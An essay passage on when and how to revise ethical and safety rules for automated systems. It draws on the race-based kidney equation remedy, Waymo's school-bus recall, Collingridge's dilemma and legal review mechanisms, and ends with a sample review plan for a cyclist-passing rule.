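In 2020 a United Nations forum approved rules for cars that steer themselves in a motorway lane at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Two years later, as the technology improved, it raised the limit to 130 and allowed automatic lane changes. Better technology can also reopen debate about a restriction that everyone had accepted. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian might both agree that cars should ignore people's age. If the utilitarian agreed partly because sensors judge age badly, better sensors would remove that reason but would not affect the Kantian's.

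The human benchmark can also change. In January 2026, the British government set a target of cutting road deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, according to the Department for Transport. A driverless fleet that now injures half as many people per mile as human drivers would injure 43% more than they did if human drivers cut their rate by 65% and the fleet's rate stayed the same. The real change in the benchmark would be harder to measure, because some of the improvement would come from better roads and the automated cars themselves. No regulator seems to have changed a rule for driverless cars for this reason yet, and Britain's draft principles don't make clear whether a car authorised in 2027 has to match the standard of a careful driver in 2035.

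Unintended effects are the best documented reason for revising the rules. OPTN, the American organ transplant network, corrected its lung score's treatment of blood type within about six months. Its correction for kidney patients took much longer and affected many more people.

There is little evidence that people's views have changed. Researchers rarely ask comparable groups the same moral questions years apart, and since individuals contradict themselves from one week to the next, a difference between two surveys may be noise. Even if everyone answered consistently, two random samples of 1,000 people could easily differ by four percentage points by chance. A rise in support from 52% to 55% would therefore be a poor reason to rewrite a car's software. Views did change in the kidney case, but mainly among doctors and administrators, who stopped treating race as a biological measurement.

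### The kidney equation

Doctors estimate how well someone's kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A healthy adult under 60 usually scores above 90, and a patient below 15 will eventually need dialysis or a transplant. In 1999 researchers changed the standard equation so that it gave Black patients higher scores. The researchers relied on a false theory about creatinine and on some studies with few Black participants, according to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

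The adjustment mattered because an adult on the American kidney list starts building up waiting time when the score falls to 20 or when dialysis begins. A widely used 2009 version of the equation multiplied a Black patient's score by 1.159. A Black woman who would otherwise have scored 20 therefore scored 23.2, and her waiting time didn't start until her unadjusted score had fallen to about 17.3. If that score was falling by two points a year, the adjustment delayed the start of her waiting time by about 16 months.

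A task force formed in 2020 by two American kidney organisations recommended an equation that does not include race. OPTN's board then banned race-based equations from its system, effective 27 July 2022. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help Black patients already on the list.

*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022) describes how OPTN tried to restore their lost time. Its committees first proposed letting hospitals choose whether to apply for the credit, because they expected large transplant programmes to object to the work. Public comments overwhelmingly favoured making applications compulsory, so that a patient's credit wouldn't depend on which hospital had listed her, and the board agreed unanimously. According to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023), the requirement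 took effect on 5 January 2023, and hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to comply.

A patient qualified if an old test put her above 20 with the race adjustment and at or below 20 without it. Someone who had scored 22 but would have scored 19 without the adjustment got credit from the date of that test. Someone who had scored 14 and would have scored 11 got no credit for that test, since she was below the threshold either way. The committees considered giving every affected patient the same credit, but rejected this because the patients' losses varied so much. Hospitals also had to notify every patient on their lists twice, before and after the review.

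Progress was slow at first. By July 2023, 6,103 credits had been completed, but only 12 of 232 active programmes had confirmed that they had finished (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). AP reports that by June 2025, more than 21,000 Black patients had received a median credit of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off.

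The transplant rate for other patients didn't change significantly, although moving one person up a list moves others down. Kidney transplants became more common overall during the study, which may have hidden some of the loss to those patients. I would still call the policy a success, because the patients it moved up had lost their places through a mistake.

However, fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit through this remedy. Some of the others had no earlier test because they learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed, and some hospitals may have lacked the staff to search old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 patients whom one hospital considered eligible.

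| What had happened to them | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

A patient whose doctor never referred her for a transplant had no place on the list to backdate. OPTN also couldn't easily find out which patients a hospital had missed. The committees had considered requiring each hospital to submit a full list of who qualified and who didn't, but that would have meant another round of public comment, so they settled for a signed statement.

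In July 2026 a patient filed a proposed class action against a Seattle hospital operator and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which has long run the system under contract (Riley, 2026, *Organ Network, Hospital Sued Over Racial Kidney Criteria*). UNOS replied that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the score (Riley, 2026, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). Whatever the court decides, that reply points to a common weakness. One body set the threshold of 20 and others chose the equation, so none of them had to examine the combined effect.

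### Stopped school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses shows how incidents can prompt revision. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to do this properly. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely.

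In some situations the cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had also designed features to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. A rule about keeping out of the way could plausibly work badly around a vehicle that others are supposed to stop for.

Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the company said it had made the updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

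NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin, on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

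This case challenges the view that a human should be in charge of such choices, because the car had stopped correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. It also shows why the choice of benchmark matters, since the car behaved much like the people around it that morning, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, Waymo would need roughly 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its repaired software fails at fewer than one stopped bus in a thousand. A few weeks without a failure may include far fewer encounters.

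Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 the regulator announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

A regulator can act to reduce the danger before a fault is repaired. The Austin schools had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. In November 2025, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on the regulator's behalf whether it would. According to NHTSA, when Waymo later found that its cars might enter closed motorway construction zones at speed, it restricted motorway driving while it worked on a remedy. Restricting the cars first seems right when doing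 so somewhat inconveniences passengers and the fault could kill someone.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects almost any attempt to regulate a new machine. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply, and looking for errors instead of waiting for them to become obvious.

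Updatable software only partly frees cars from the second half of the dilemma. A company can change the software in thousands of cars within days, but an update can't add a sensor, and it takes much longer to redesign streets that a city has built around the cars. The kidney equation was a single line of arithmetic, and its race adjustment could have been deleted in a minute, yet it remained in use for more than twenty years. It was much harder to get laboratories, hospitals and the transplant network to act together, and to find the old test results.

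Easy updates also make it harder to show that a fleet is safe. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no more dangerous than American drivers, which would take about 138 weeks at two million miles a week. If the company replaces the software every eight weeks, each version drives only about 16 million miles, too few to show this.

### Ways to require a review

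A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule at a set time or after a set event. The main legal tools differ in what starts the review and how easily people can ignore the result.

| Tool | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single evaluation | Under Germany's law of 2021, the transport ministry had to evaluate the new rules after the end of 2023 and inform parliament | The date arrived when hardly any driverless cars were on German roads |
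| Annual report | Britain's transport secretary must publish conclusions each year on how safely the authorised fleet drives | The duty is to report, not to change anything |
| Review article | Under article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission reviews the list of banned practices every year and the whole act by August 2029, then every four years | The act leaves most rules for cars to other laws and excludes military systems |
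| Expiry date | Hospitals had 365 days to apply for kidney waiting-time credit | People who need longer lose out |
| Incident trigger | A federal investigation led to Waymo's recall | No single incident reveals a small shift in risk |

Britain's annual report is probably the most useful of these for finding out who bears the risk, because injuries to cyclists can add up over a year without any one crash looking unusual. Parliament could easily fix its weakness by requiring the minister to explain, whenever a group's injury rate rises, why she is keeping the rule.

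Expiry dates suit permissions better than protections. If parliament is too busy to renew permission to test cars without a safety driver, companies lose some time, but if it is too busy to renew a ban on ranking people by age, people lose the protection although nobody has argued against it. The kidney committees wanted a deadline because they couldn't have enforced the hospitals' duty without one.

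### The case for leaving rules alone

Every change has a drawback, even when the new rule is better. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules which change too often can't guide people, who need to know what to expect. A cyclist who has learned that driverless cars wait behind her until the road is clear will ride differently from one who expects them to squeeze past. If the manufacturer changes the rule overnight, she may find out only when a car passes close to her.

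Revising a rule also divides people who suffered the same harm into those hurt before the change and those hurt after it. Suppose a manufacturer programs its cars to give cyclists more room starting in March. The family of a cyclist killed in February will ask why the cars didn't give him that room. American federal courts generally don't let a victim use a later safety fix to prove that the earlier design was defective. This is meant to keep manufacturers from delaying fixes for fear of creating evidence against themselves. It protects future cyclists, but it makes the family's claim harder to prove.

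Reviews also favour groups that can afford to attend all of them. A volunteer for a cycling group may answer one consultation, while a carmaker's staff will answer every one. The kidney consultation is an encouraging exception. According to Poff, transplant programmes took part more than any other group, yet the comments favoured giving them more work.

Finally, cars using old and new rules will be on the road at the same time. Suppose a new rule lets a car cross the centre line slightly to pass a cyclist, on the assumption that an oncoming automated car will move towards its own kerb. This may be safe once every automated car has the update. Until then, an oncoming car with the old version won't move over, and a human driver may not either. Engineers therefore have to test how cars with the new rule interact with cars running the versions already in use, as well as with each other.

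These arguments support fewer changes with more notice, but they don't justify keeping a rule that is hurting people. A sensible regulator would let makers correct dangerous faults immediately and save changes in values for scheduled reviews.

### Machines that adjust their own trade-offs

Some engineers want machines to revise their ethical trade-offs while operating, instead of waiting for a review. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that no ethical setting fixed at the design stage will stay acceptable to everyone, because people's preferences differ and change with the situation. They would keep the machines' revisions within limits set by law and safety rules.

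Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. It can never break aviation rules, but it can change how it balances good data against disturbing wildlife or intruding on people's privacy. It might accept worse data in a season when animals are easily disturbed. Designers would specify how the drone learns about preferences and handles conflicts between them, but leave the preferences themselves open. They present this as a research programme, not a tested system.

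The idea is attractive for wildlife and privacy, but riskier for life-and-death choices. A car that slows down near a school is applying a fixed rule to a new place, but one that learned from complaints to leave cyclists less room would be changing the rule. Passengers can complain through an app, while a cyclist may not know which company to call, so complaints would tend to shift the rule towards what passengers want.

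One answer is for a regulator to approve a range of weights and let the car's software adjust them within it. But even a narrow range can leave a large moral choice to the software. In the earlier example of two paths past a cyclist, the car switched paths when *w*, the extra weight given to the person at greatest risk, reached one third. A permitted range from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore let the software choose either path, although one kills far more cyclists.

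Whoever has the authority to set the weight should also authorise any change to it, including changes that the software calculates. The regulator would need to see which decisions change as the weight varies within the range, approve the method of adjustment and keep a record of every setting. If makers can't provide the information this requires, the weight should stay fixed between reviews.

### A review plan for one rule

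The following plan covers one rule, which requires a car to wait behind a cyclist until it can pass at least 1.5 metres away. The numbers are only examples.

| Question | Provision |
|---|---|
| What does the operator measure? | The distance and speed of every pass, hard braking near bicycles, and injuries to cyclists, passengers and others, with separate figures for children, darkness and narrow roads |
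| What triggers a review? | A cyclist's death, 13 serious injuries to cyclists in a year, more than one pass in a thousand closer than 1.5 metres, or three years since the last review |
| Whom does the regulator consult? | Cyclists, parents, other drivers, operators, and a new random sample of the public who answer the same questions as the last one |
| Who may change the software? | The maker may make the car more cautious at once and must tell the regulator within a day, but only the regulator may approve a smaller distance |
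| What happens to past victims? | The regulator re-examines their crashes under the new rule |

The calculation behind the figure of 13 assumes that careful human drivers making the same passes would seriously injure an average of ten cyclists a year. If the fleet is exactly as safe, it will injure 13 or more by chance in about 21% of years. If it is 50% more dangerous, it will do so in about 73% of years.

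A regulator who wanted fewer false alarms could raise the trigger to 16, which an equally safe fleet would reach in only about 5% of years. But then a fleet 50% more dangerous would escape review in more than half of years. Since a review does far less harm than several broken spines, the lower trigger seems better. Either way, the distance measurements should give an earlier warning.

Even a cautious change needs review. A car that gives a cyclist two metres of space may have to cross the centre line, so the regulator should check within a month whether the risk has shifted to oncoming motorists. After any repair, the operator should report how many times the new version has passed a cyclist, so that nobody mistakes a short period without incidents for success.

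The plan's provision for past victims is modelled on the kidney case, where hospitals recalculated old test results with a new equation. The operator would keep its records of every injury for ten years. If a review found that 1.5 metres was too little, the regulator would replay the earlier crashes with the larger distance. It would then tell each victim or bereaved family in writing whether the new rule would probably have prevented the injury.

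If a review found that the revised rule would have changed the outcome of a past crash, an industry fund would top up the compensation of the victims or their families, even if they had already settled. The finding wouldn't count as proof that the old design was defective, because makers would then have a strong reason to argue against changing the rule. The fund couldn't undo a cyclist's death the way a hospital can restore a patient's place in a queue, but the family would at least learn what the review found.
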